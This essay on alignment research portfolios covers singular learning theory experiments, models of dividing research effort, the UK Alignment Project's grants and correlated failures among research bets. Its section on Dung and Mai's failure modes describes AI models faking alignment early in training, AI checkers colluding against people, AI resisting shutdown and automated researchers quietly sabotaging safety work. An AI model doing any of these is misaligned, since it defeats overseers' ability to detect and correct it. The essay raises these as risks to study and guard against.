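Wang and Murfet tried this on small networks that learned to recognise correctly nested brackets. They excluded strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order from the training data, so a network could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by counting the brackets. Testing the network on the excluded strings showed which method it had learned.

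The networks trained on the original data classified an average of 31% of those strings correctly. Wang and Murfet then added examples that were nearly nested, which they expected to make the nesting method more complex. All 100 networks trained on the new data learned to count, and their average score fell to 0.4%. A different set of extra examples raised the average to 49.7%. Both methods gave the same answers on all the added examples, so the examples changed what the networks learned without including any case where counting gives the wrong answer.

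This is a small version of the choice between being honest and appearing honest. But Wang and Murfet knew both methods in advance and had networks that used each one. Their push towards nesting also succeeded for an unexpected reason. They had meant to raise λ for counting, but λ fell for both methods, and much further for nesting.

The largest practical test of patterning came in September, when Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied it to a reward model with nine billion parameters in *Patterning in Practice*. Reward models score a chatbot's answers during training, and they tend to give higher scores to long, heavily formatted answers even when these are wrong. Wang and colleagues reweighted 74,508 pairs of answers and retrained the model. When the correct answer was shorter or plainer than the wrong one, the retrained model picked it 56.6% of the time, up from 42.4%.

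Its overall accuracy hardly changed, because it did worse when the correct answer was longer or more elaborate. It also became much worse at preferring a useful answer to an unnecessary refusal. Wang and colleagues traced most of this to 2,112 pairs in which the worse answer was a short refusal. Restoring the original weights of those pairs removed about two thirds of the damage on the most affected questions. An advantage of the method is that developers can see which examples caused a side effect and correct them.

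The new weights also worked on smaller and larger models from the same family, but much less well on a model from another company. The researchers chose the weights using the same benchmark they used to measure the improvement, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere. Another technique, SteerRM, achieved a similar improvement on a different reward model without any retraining, whereas patterning needed about 2,000 hours of computing on advanced chips just to calculate the weights. The experiment shows that patterning can be useful on a fairly large model, but it is not strong evidence that developers need singular learning theory to fix this sort of bias.

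#### An independent test of the measurements

The people who developed patterning also ran these experiments. Ji and colleagues, at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested the underlying measurements on Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter language model. They identified the parts of the model that help it match brackets by removing or altering parts and seeing how its predictions changed. They then checked whether λ picked out the same parts.

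It did so fairly well in the finished model, where the correlation between a part's estimated λ and the effect of removing it was 0.64. The correlation fell to 0.16 on brackets in ordinary text, though the researchers had not worked out which parts of the model handled those. A measurement that works mainly on an artificial task would be of little use for finding dishonesty in a chatbot.

They also found a problem with the usual way of estimating λ. Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large network, so researchers make many random changes to the parameters, pull them back towards the trained values, and average the rise in loss. In Pythia-1B, the standard procedure moved each parameter by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it no longer measured the immediate surroundings of the trained solution. When the pull was strong enough to prevent this, the estimate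 reflected the pull and contained almost no information about the model.

When Ji and colleagues kept the changes small by other means, ordinary curvature (how steeply the loss rises in each direction, as with w²) accounted for nearly all of the estimate. In one set of measurements, the correction for terms like w⁴ was only about 0.03% of it. Singular learning theory may still explain why curvature matters, but its more distinctive mathematics added very little in this test.

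Timaeus, the research group where Murfet worked, had reported in its review of 2024 that scaling its main techniques to models with billions of parameters had removed its main doubts about tractability. The techniques do run on models that large, but after the test on Pythia-1B it is less clear what they measure.

### Whether the theory describes real training

Developers train networks by gradient descent, which starts from one random setting of the parameters and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the loss. Bayesian learning instead weighs every possible setting at once. A simple solution could have a large volume and still lie somewhere that gradient descent rarely reaches.

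*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes one proposed link, which is to treat the area around the network's current parameters as a small Bayesian model. Wang and Murfet say the match between gradient descent and Bayesian learning has some theoretical and experimental support but remains a hypothesis. Their bracket experiments add to that support, but frontier models are much larger and trained in more complicated ways.

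UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a research agenda, lists several parts of ordinary training that nobody fully understands, such as the effects of random noise and of the learning rate. Another gap it lists is reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error and its own behaviour changes the data it sees next. This gap is especially important for alignment because many of the worst failures people fear would come from AI pursuing rewards. The agenda also includes the open question of whether λ can predict when a model will become more or less honest.

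Mathematicians can study the link between Bayesian learning and gradient descent, and could prove that it holds under certain assumptions, but they can't make it hold for the networks that companies train. They are still better placed than Ada is with F, because F's least likely condition is that developers will use the gatekeeper, and no theorem could show whether they will.

The theory's current problems also call for skills that many geometers lack. Someone has to design a better way to sample parameters and run careful experiments on large models. A statistician or an experienced machine-learning engineer might now contribute more than another pure mathematician, even though the bet comes from mathematics.

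Success would also leave open what developers should aim for. Resolution, which Murfet and other researchers from Timaeus helped to found, expects the theory to provide ways to influence a model, but somebody would still have to decide how the model should behave and recognise when it behaves that way. Resolution hopes that scalable oversight will help with this.

A mathematician could instead start with a definition of alignment. Shallow Review's *Theory*, an online catalogue of alignment research, describes the learning-theoretic agenda, which the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy leads. The agenda aims for a mathematical theory of intelligent agents that covers both humans and the AI that people want, and defines exactly what it means for the two to be aligned. Researchers would then work out what kind of training could produce such an AI. This approach depends on developers building something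 the theory covers, rather than on gradient descent favouring a small λ. Much of the existing theory concerns idealised agents such as Solomonoff inductors, which make predictions by considering every possible computer program and could not run on any real computer. UK AISI is asking for guarantees about agents that could run on real hardware. A mathematician who prefers exact definitions to experiments might be more useful here, but would probably wait longer to find out whether the work applied to anything.

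For singular learning theory, the conditions are:

| Condition | Mathematician's control |
|---|---|
| The mathematics is correct for networks that learn in a Bayesian way | Inside |
| Researchers can measure λ and susceptibilities reliably in very large models | Partly inside |
| Gradient descent and reinforcement learning favour the solutions the theory predicts | Outside, though mathematicians can study it |
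| Aligned and misaligned solutions differ in ways these measurements can detect | Outside |
| Someone can specify the behaviour to aim for and recognise it | Mostly outside |
| AI companies change their training data in response | Outside |

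## When individual choices add up to a diversified portfolio

Conclusion B is about many experts each choosing for themselves, as Ada has. Because they come from different fields, their choices are supposed to give alignment a well-diversified research portfolio.

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, explained why a group should spread its members across methods. He imagined chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that crystallography is more likely to work, so every chemist uses it. But only model-building would have worked for this molecule, so they never find the structure. Each chemist chose sensibly, but the group would have done better if some of them had used the method they all thought less likely to work.

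Kitcher also gives real cases. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move a continent, but the geologist Alexander du Toit and a few others kept working on continental drift, which turned out to be right. Joseph Priestley kept defending phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly released, long after most chemists had given it up. Priestley was wrong, but Kitcher thinks it wasn't bad for chemistry that someone gave the theory every chance.

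### Ten researchers and two bets

Suppose ten equally skilled researchers can each join bet A or bet B, and the bets succeed or fail independently. If n people work on a bet, its chance of success is

A: 0.10 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ)

B: 0.06 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ)

The first person on A gives it a 5% chance, the second raises that to 7.5%, and each further person closes half of the remaining gap to 10%. B works the same way but can never get past 6%.

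| People on A | People on B | Chance that at least one bet succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10.0% |
| 9 | 1 | 12.7% |
| 7 | 3 | 14.7% |
| 5 | 5 | **14.9%** |
| 3 | 7 | 14.2% |
| 1 | 9 | 10.7% |
| 0 | 10 | 6.0% |

If everyone joins A, the better bet, they get 10.0%. The tenth person on A adds about a hundredth of a percentage point, but would add 2.7 points as the first on B.

Now suppose the researchers follow their expertise, and one of them was trained in A's field and nine in B's. They get 10.7%, which is hardly better than when they all join A. They are now spread across both bets, but the split depends on where they trained, and most of them trained for reasons that had nothing to do with either bet.

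The supply of experts for each bet doesn't have to match the bet's promise closely. Any split between 7–3 and 3–7 comes within a percentage point of the best result. The serious losses come when almost no one works on a good bet.

Kitcher mentions retraining as one thing that can stop scientists from spreading well. Suppose each of the nine B experts has a skill ratio of 2, and so would count as half a person on A. If two of them move to A anyway, the chance that at least one bet succeeds rises from 10.7% to 13.0%, and if four move, it rises to 14.1%. But the break-even rule, applied without regard to colleagues, would keep all nine on B, because their skill ratio is higher than the promise ratio of 1.67. In this example, conclusion A looks true to every expert who ignores the others, and conclusion B is false.

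The ten can do better if they know which bets the others have chosen. If equally skilled people join one at a time, each choosing the bet where they add the most, they end up split five and five. Each person makes the same calculation Ada made when Dev was already on F.

Kitcher's more surprising result is that selfish people can also do well. Suppose whoever solves the problem wins a prize, and everyone working on the successful bet has an equal chance of winning it. A bet then becomes less attractive as more people join, because a newcomer shares the odds with everyone already there. Ignoring the small chance that both bets succeed, seven of the ten would settle on A and three on B, for a 14.7% chance of success. Credit here provides the kind of signal that prices provide in a market, which Ada and Dev lacked. Viola (2015) argues in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* that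 the spread of effort in science never depends on such an invisible hand alone, because institutions inside and outside science also affect it.

### How quickly a bet fills up

These results depend on how quickly each extra person becomes less useful. A bet that five people can almost exhaust is an extreme case. If each person closes only 5% of the remaining gap instead of half, the chance of success is 4.0% with all ten people on A and 3.6% with an even split. Ten people are too few to crowd A, so they should all join it, but a hundred people should split about 55 to 45 in favor of A.

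Kitcher gives a formula for bets of this kind. If the chance of success is p(1 − e^(−kn)), where k measures how quickly the bet responds to more people, the best number to put on A out of N people is

n = (kN + ln p_A − ln p_B) ÷ 2k

If each person halves the gap, k is about 0.69 and the formula assigns 5.4 of the ten people to A. Doubling A's promise would add only half a person. If each person instead closes 5% of the gap, doubling A's promise would move about seven people out of a hundred to A.

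When two research bets each need only a few people, researchers who disagree about which is better can often ignore the disagreement and make sure both have people. They need to settle it if the bets could use far more people than are available. Nobody has measured whether the sixth person on an alignment moonshot adds a lot or very little, but someone already working on one could at least say what a sixth person would do.

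### When it is better to concentrate

Some bets achieve almost nothing until enough people join. Kitcher models this with a chance of success that rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. If a bet needs ten people to reach its full promise, n people achieve this fraction of it:

3x² − 2x³, where x = n ÷ 10

One person gives the bet less than 3% of its maximum chance of success, and five give it half. With ten researchers and the same maximum chances of 10% and 6%, an even split gives less than 8%, while putting everyone on A gives 10%. If five people were enough for each bet to reach its maximum, an even split would give 15.4% and would again be better. Kitcher's general result for this kind of bet is that everybody should join the better one when it needs the whole workforce or more.

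Guaranteed safe AI is probably a bet of this kind. A gatekeeper with a verifier and a specification provides no protection if it lacks a world model. A funder who divided the money equally among ten such projects could end up with ten unfinished gatekeepers. Short timelines make this worse, since a project that needs eight years would be little use if dangerous AI arrives in four. Work on singular learning theory seems less exposed to these risks, because small teams have already produced methods that others can test.

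It is also hard for one person to leave a crowded bet when the alternative needs a critical mass of people. Someone who moves alone from A to an empty B contributes almost nothing there, even if five people moving together would contribute a lot. Kitcher found that a large community of prize-seekers can get stuck on one method for this reason. His remedy is a laboratory director, who can move the whole laboratory to another method. A funder can do the same by paying for a team. An expert considering an empty bet should find out who else would join.

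The case for concentration assumes that somebody can pick the right bet. A funder who put all ten people on B by mistake would get 6%. The argument is also convenient for anyone who already runs a large project and wants to expand it. It would be safer to pay two people to spend six months looking for whatever might stop each of several bets, and then build one full team around one that still looks viable.

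### Searching without knowing the options

Kitcher's chemists know which methods exist and roughly how good they are, an assumption that later models drop. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, simulated scientists moving around a grid where each square is an approach to a topic. Most of the approaches are worthless, but the grid has two hills where the results are significant. "Followers" prefer approaches that others have tried, and "mavericks" avoid them. Weisberg and Muldoon reported that mavericks led followers to discover more, and that a mixture of the two was therefore ideal in many fields.

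*Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, 2015) identified a mistake in the program. Followers should have returned to an approach that someone had already tried only if it was better than their current one, but the program also let them return to one that was equally good. On flat ground, a follower would therefore move back and forth between two squares forever. Mavericks seemed to help largely because the followers were stuck. With the mistake corrected, the mavericks made discoveries but didn't help the followers make any. A group of 100 followers explored 23% of the valuable ground on their own, and 21% when 50 mavericks joined them.

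Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, also thought the original assumptions were implausible, and built a different landscape model. In that model, a mixture of explorers and followers can do better after all. So whether mavericks help others depends on the details of the model. Alexander and colleagues warn that on more complicated landscapes, it may depend on facts nobody can know in advance.

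Conclusion B requires a weaker claim than this. Alexander and colleagues distinguish between people working on different things and people choosing what to work on in different ways, and their criticism concerns the second. They accept that scientists gain from dividing up the work, if only because they avoid repeating each other and can use their different talents. So Kitcher's argument for spreading out still holds. But these simulations give little support to a funder who recruits neuroscientists on the grounds that outsiders will change how everyone else thinks.

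#### Sharing results too quickly

A diversified portfolio also has to last long enough to be useful. Kevin Zollman (2007, 2010) simulated scientists who learn from each other's results. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) describes this work as showing that closely connected groups with similar methods can settle on an early favourite before its rivals have had a fair trial. Its historical example is stomach ulcers. An influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria as the cause, and nearly everyone went on to study stomach acid. A few people stuck with the bacterial theory, and in 1984 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren published the evidence that revived it.

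Experts who stay in separate fields are somewhat protected against this. A geometer and a neuroscientist read different journals and go to different conferences, so a fashion in one field takes time to reach the other. But they may be just as slow to hear that a bet has failed. The ulcer case is easy to remember because the minority was right, but for every such group, many others may have spent decades on a mistake.

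#### When everyone asks the same AI

AI could lead researchers to crowd into the same approaches again. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulates 100 research teams that each make 20 yes-or-no decisions about how to work. An AI system can advise them on ten of the decisions, and it tells every team to copy whichever team is currently doing best. The variety of approaches fell by 25% on average.

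When the decisions were largely independent and teams asked for AI advice only moderately often, the community found better approaches than it would have without AI. When the decisions were closely connected, advice that had worked for one team didn't suit the others, and heavy use of AI left the community worse off. Teams with broad skills of their own had the most to lose, and their early gains often turned into losses. Advice tailored to each team's circumstances helped in more cases, and light use of it preserved as much variety as having no AI, or slightly more.

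Unlike alignment researchers, the simulated teams can see at once how good an approach is, and they are choosing between methods for one problem rather than between bets. But the simulation suggests that making it easier to change fields could leave experts less spread out across bets. The difficulty of retraining is bad for each expert who wants to move, but it is also one of the few things keeping experts on different bets. If logicians and neuroscientists could move freely, and all asked the same two or three AI models which bet was most promising, they might all get the same answer and, like Kitcher's chemists, make the same choice.

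### What conclusion B requires

Experts who choose bets that fit their training will produce a good portfolio if four conditions hold: the supply of experts for each bet roughly matches its promise, each bet has diminishing returns at its present size, every promising bet has a field that can supply people for it, and the bets fail largely independently.

Nothing ensures that the first condition holds. Universities trained today's mathematicians and neuroscientists to meet demand for other things, so the number of each is little evidence of where alignment will be solved. There may also be too few people in every field who know how to run a long shot. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (O'Connor, 2019) simulates laboratories that compete to place their students, who then start laboratories of their own. Risky laboratories can do well because a few huge successes place many students,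 but if those students can't repeat their adviser's success, cautious laboratories gradually take over. O'Connor presents this as a possibility and doesn't measure how often it happens in science. The first condition at least doesn't require a precise split, because a wide range of splits does nearly as well as the best one.

People probably overlook the third condition most, because a bet without experts has nobody to argue for it. Byrnes's question about what makes something rewarding might have remained such a bet if he had stayed in physics.

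Independence is the hardest condition to check, because bets that look unrelated can depend on the same fact about AI companies or AI itself.

Kitcher's model also assumes that everyone can tell whether an answer is correct. Suppose that both teams of five always produce something that looks like a solution, and nobody can tell whether it works. Developers who could use only one would do best to choose A's, which has a 9.7% chance of being right. That is slightly worse than the 10.0% chance from putting everyone on A, so splitting the researchers has gained the developers nothing. Alignment may face this problem, because nobody yet knows how to check that a reward function will keep a superintelligence kind. Paying people to test the results may therefore add more to a portfolio than paying for another approach.

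### When experts converge on one problem

Experts from different fields sometimes choose the same problem. Murfet, a geometer, studies which of many possible solutions a neural network will learn. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, physicists at Stanford, are working on much the same question with a grant from the UK's Alignment Project, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* reports that engineering professor Ben Van Roy has a grant for a mathematical model of how training could produce a catastrophically misaligned AI.

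When several experts choose the same problem, their agreement is evidence that it is promising if they chose it independently. Suppose experts are three times as likely to choose a problem when it is promising as when it isn't. Someone who gave the problem a 10% chance of being promising should raise that to 25% when one expert chooses it, and to 75% when three choose it independently. If the second and third were only following the first, or all three were answering the same funder's advertisement, the figure should stay near 25%. A funder can learn a good deal about whether the choices were independent by asking each expert when they started on the problem and what they had read.

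Even when researchers independently choose the same problem, their agreement can mislead. Three people with mathematical training may each choose a problem because it is easy to state mathematically, whether or not it is a promising one.

How much diversity the field loses depends on whether the experts also share a method. Murfet is trying to understand the usual way of training networks. Silverstein and Ganguli want to replace the usual training algorithm with one whose results follow a known probability distribution. If ordinary training did not favour the solutions that singular learning theory predicts, that would undermine Murfet's bet but not theirs. Both bets would probably fail if the mathematics could not distinguish aligned solutions from misaligned ones. A funder should therefore treat them as only partly independent.

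Methods applied to the same problem can also make each other more useful. James Watson and Francis Crick used Rosalind Franklin's X-ray data to build their model of DNA's structure, although Kitcher treats crystallography and model-building as rivals. A funder who had kept the two methods apart for the sake of diversity would have delayed the discovery.

### Who set the spread in the Alignment Project

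The Alignment Project, which the AI Security Institute launched in July 2025, comes closest to a real test of conclusion B. Its call for applications invited people from many fields "who may have never considered this topic before," and it received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60 with a total of £27 million, or about £450,000 per project.

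The institute says the 60 projects cover fields including mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. The table shows six of the projects. The institute described three, Stanford announced two, and the ELLIS Institute (2026) announced its own.

| Project | Researchers | Main field |
|---|---|---|
| An AI that judges the reliability of information and keeps its reasoning open to inspection | LawZero | Machine learning |
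| Rules and incentives for controlling AI | Bergemann, Morris and colleagues | Economics |
| More predictable training | Silverstein and Ganguli | Physics |
| A mathematical model of misalignment | Van Roy | Engineering |
| What data would reflect people's honest preferences | Duchi, Van Roy and Johari | Statistics |
| Whether models can tell that they are being tested | Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko and Geiping | Machine learning |

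Only two of the six are mainly machine learning, which suggests that the project attracted other disciplines. But six grants are too few to estimate each discipline's share of all 60, and the institute chose its three to illustrate the range.

The institute received more than 13 applications for each grant, so it had a lot of choice over the mix of projects. Its published criteria for the shortlist were relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the ability of the team. Reviewers can score a proposal on all of these without considering what the other proposals cover. If the institute had simply funded the 60 highest-scoring proposals, the mix would have depended on who applied and on which fields' researchers wrote the most convincing proposals.

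The institute also influenced who applied. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* presents the agenda as questions for particular disciplines and suggests that readers go straight to their own, which makes the advice to stay in one's field part of funding policy. In *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, the institute says it deliberately chose areas that it thought the AI safety community underrated. One part of the agenda is about whether robust mechanism design, the study of rules that work even when their designer knows little about the players, could help with alignment. It cites a 2005 paper by Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who later won one of the grants. They might have applied anyway, but a funder can evidently encourage economists to apply by including questions from their field.

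The agenda partly depended on which experts were available. The AI Security Institute explains that it covers some areas in more detail mostly because its staff and collaborators had already worked on them. The seven experts it lists as guiding the project's research focus have specialties too. Two of them, Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, are computer scientists who praise the project for seeking provable guarantees. Such experts may bring the same mix of knowledge and bias that Li found in grant reviewers.

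So the funder probably influenced the spread more than the applicants did, though not always by deliberately choosing a balance. The institute could settle much of this by publishing the number of applications, shortlisted proposals and grants in each field. If economists submitted 5% of the applications and won 15% of the grants, the reviewers changed the mix. If the two shares were equal, the mix came from who applied, and the institute could change it mainly through its agenda.

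The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now says that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to run other academic grants. The awards ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and the ELLIS Institute's award will support five researchers for two years. Grants like these may be enough for a research agenda in which the first few people achieve the most. An agenda that needs a critical mass of researchers could run out of money before it produces anything, so experts who change fields to join one have reason to ask who will fund it after the second year.

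## Finding the failures that bets in different fields share

Suppose a funder makes ten long-shot bets, each with a 5% chance of success. If the bets are independent, there is a 59.9% chance (0.95¹⁰) that all ten fail, and so a 40.1% chance that at least one succeeds.

Now suppose all ten bets can succeed only if AI companies accept a slower product, and there is a 20% chance that they will. If they do, each bet has a 25% chance of success. Each bet still has a 5% chance overall (0.2 × 0.25), so someone who examined the bets one at a time would notice no difference. But the chance of at least one success is only 18.9%.

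The companies' willingness is a shared condition, something that must hold for several bets to succeed. If a shared condition holds with probability c, and each of n bets then succeeds independently with probability q, the chance of at least one success is

c × (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ)

However many bets the funder adds, this cannot rise above c.

| Number of bets | Independent | One shared condition (20%) | Perfectly correlated |
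|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 15.3% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 18.9% | 5.0% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 19.9% | 5.0% |

Ten bets produce half a success on average in every column. When the bets all depend on the companies cooperating, there are usually no successes, but if the companies do cooperate there are two or three, though one would have been enough.

An eleventh bet that needed the same condition would add 0.3 percentage points to the 18.9%. A bet that didn't need the condition would add 4.1 points if it had the same 5% chance of success, and would still add 0.3 points if its chance were only about 0.35%.

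Correlation matters much less in a small portfolio. Ada first gave F a 4% chance and N a 10% chance. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 13.6%. If both depend on a condition that has a 40% chance of holding, it is 13.0%. Two long shots would rarely both succeed anyway, so Ada loses little by ignoring the overlap, but a funder with twenty bets could lose most of the benefit they expected from diversifying.

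The value of c can be low even when no single condition is alarming. If four independent conditions each have a two-thirds chance of holding, there is only about a 20% chance that all four hold.

### Separate authors who made the same mistakes

We might expect people who trained in different fields and have never met to fail for different reasons. Software engineers have relied on a similar assumption. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. If the programmers' mistakes are independent, two versions will rarely fail on the same input. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps on its A310 airliner.

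Knight and Leveson tested the assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared their answers with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

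Six of the programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. Programs written at different universities also failed together. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and an Irvine program that was right on 99.9% of the whole set failed on all 323 of them.

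Some of the mistakes were simple. One way to check whether three points lie on a straight line is to test whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot about 180. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers.

About half of the faults affected two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of the problem were harder than others, and the students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts had caused them the most trouble. The researchers also suggested that testing catches the mistakes that only one person makes and leaves the subtler ones that many people make. They did not blame the instructions, which engineers had already corrected during an earlier experiment.

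Either explanation could apply to alignment. If the problem has a hard part, specialists from every field will eventually run into it. Bets with obvious flaws also tend to lose their staff and funding, so the surviving bets may have weaknesses that are harder to see and more widely shared.

The experiment used one small program, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to others. They claimed only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the assumption of independence implies, not that it is useless. Some supporters of the method attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. A logician and a neuroscientist also differ more than two computer science students working from the same instructions, so their technical mistakes should overlap less. But many of the conditions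 that alignment bets share concern companies, governments and the AI itself, and a researcher's training makes little difference to those.

People have started experimenting with N-version programming again now that language models can write many versions of a program cheaply, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). If the same model writes every version, shared mistakes seem even more likely than they were among the students. Alignment bets that rely on the same model for much of their research could have this problem too.

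### Alignment techniques that fail together

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, looked for shared failures among seven alignment techniques. Three of them train a model on feedback about its answers:

- In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the answers.
- In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another AI rates them, guided by written rules.
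- In weak-to-strong generalisation, the supervisor is weaker than the model, and developers hope the model will outdo its teacher.

Debate has two AIs argue in front of a human judge. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into parts that weaker AIs can do. Developers train a stronger AI on the combined work, then repeat the process. Representation engineering finds patterns inside a network that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and alters them. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have proposed Scientist AI, which would explain and predict things without having goals of its own.

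A failure mode is a condition under which a technique has a real chance of not providing safety. Dung and Mai considered seven:

- **Safety tax:** developers can't or won't pay what the technique costs.
- **Capability jump:** AI becomes extremely capable, or improves very suddenly.
- **Early deception:** models start pretending to be aligned early in their training.
- **Collusion:** AI systems that are supposed to check each other cooperate against people.
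- **Emergent misalignment:** narrow training makes a model behave badly in general, as in the insecure-code experiments.
- **Hard evaluation:** judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- **Bad generalisation:** a model behaves well in training but not in new situations.

The table gives their verdicts. "Yes" means that the technique is prone to the failure.

| Technique | Safety tax | Capability jump | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Bad generalisation |
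|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

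RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have identical rows, and RLHF differs only on collusion, because all its feedback comes from people. These three are the cheap techniques that fit easily into how companies already train models. A company that used all three would have much less protection than it would get from three techniques that fail in different ways.

The two techniques with the most different rows, Scientist AI and iterated amplification, both carry a high safety tax. Dung and Mai expect a Scientist AI to be substantially less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, and iterated amplification needs a person to break down every task. They doubt that private companies would pay for either and suggest that publicly funded projects might.

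They are also hopeful about combining debate with representation engineering, since bad generalisation is the only failure the two share. In the safety tax column, though, one method can't make up for the other's weakness. Debate may expose a deception that representation engineering misses, but representation engineering can't reduce debate's safety tax.

These verdicts are Dung and Mai's own judgements, based on the literature, and they call the analysis exploratory. They also treat likely and remote failure modes alike, so the number of failure modes in a technique's row of the table is a poor measure of its risk. Their text and table seem to disagree in places. The table lists neither early deception nor collusion as a failure mode of iterated amplification, but they write in the text that AIs working on different subtasks may be prone to both. If the text is right, the technique has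 four failure modes and is no longer one of the safest.

#### Why a portfolio of bets is different

Dung and Mai write mainly about layered defences, where developers use several techniques on the same system so that one can stop what another misses. If ten layers each have a 10% chance of failing, independently, they all fail together once in ten billion times. If their failures are perfectly correlated, they all fail one time in ten, so someone who assumed independence would underestimate the risk by a factor of a billion. Perfect correlation also makes it more likely that all ten moonshots fail, but only raises the chance from 60% to 95%.

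Layers also have to work together on one system. Iterated amplification and debate assume that a model learns its abilities and its alignment in the same process, but companies don't train models that way now. Moonshots don't have to be compatible, because the field needs only one to succeed. But somebody has to recognise which one has, whereas developers can run all their layers without knowing which will matter.

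Dung and Mai briefly consider a more portfolio-like use of techniques, keeping some in reserve in case conditions change. For example, if AI systems began to resist being shut down, developers could switch to a training method that makes resistance less likely. Most moonshots are reserves of this kind. The method of listing failure modes also works for moonshots, but the scores mostly don't apply to them, because five of the seven techniques modify the deep learning that companies already do.

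### Conditions that cut across fields

The next table applies the method to bets from different fields by rating how much each one depends on four conditions largely outside its researchers' control. The entries are rough judgements, and a specialist could reasonably change several of them.

| Bet | Enough time | Adoption by developers | Fit with the AI actually built | A correct statement of what people want |
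|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed safe AI | High | High | Low, since it can check work from any AI | High |
| Reward functions for brain-like AI | Medium, since brain-like AI may arrive late | Medium, since its builders need some reward function | High | Medium, since social instincts might do part of the job |
| Singular learning theory | Medium, since some methods already run on current models | Medium | Medium | Medium |
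| Learning-theoretic agenda | High | High | High | Medium, since the theory is meant to help define it |
| Mainstream work | Low | Low | High | Medium |

Ada's two bets differ most in whether they need AI to take a particular form. A gatekeeper depends little on how the AI behind it learned, but research on the brain's reward function may be worth little if language models reach superintelligence first. People who want to diversify across kinds of AI could therefore support both. Supporting both would protect them less against an unwilling industry, and a mistaken account of what people want could ruin either bet.

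Dung and Mai point out that even a provably safe system can fail if its definition of safety is too narrow, or if it performs too poorly for anyone to use. Bets from mathematics and neuroscience can fail in the same two ways.

One event can worsen several columns at once. ARIA changed course when AI progress left less time for its programme and an international agreement to adopt gatekeepers looked less likely. Faster progress could easily have contributed to both. If there is a two-thirds chance of having enough time and a two-thirds chance of adoption, and the two are independent, the chance of getting both is 44%. If a slower race would bring both, that chance could be as high as 67%. Multiplying the probabilities of many conditions as if they were independent can therefore make a bet look worse than it is.

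A fifth column might be trustworthy help from AI. In its launch post, *Sequent*, Irving's organisation described investing heavily in automating its research, reasoning that theory offers good ways to filter what automated researchers produce and that a proof is worth a thousand experiments. Guaranteed safe AI also relies on AI to write models and proofs. In the interview *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano thinks no current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will find the answer as they become more capable. If those systems are good at proofs but bad at open-ended research, or if they quietly sabotage the work, researchers in every field will be relying on the same faulty help.

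### How much time the bets have

Forecasters now expect AI to surpass people sooner than they used to, but their forecasts still differ by more than a decade. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues gave the view of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They see a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

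Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making AI progress about twice as fast as before, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues infer that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. They had therefore been too cautious, but a model that gave such low odds to what METR then estimated may not be a reliable guide to the next few years either.

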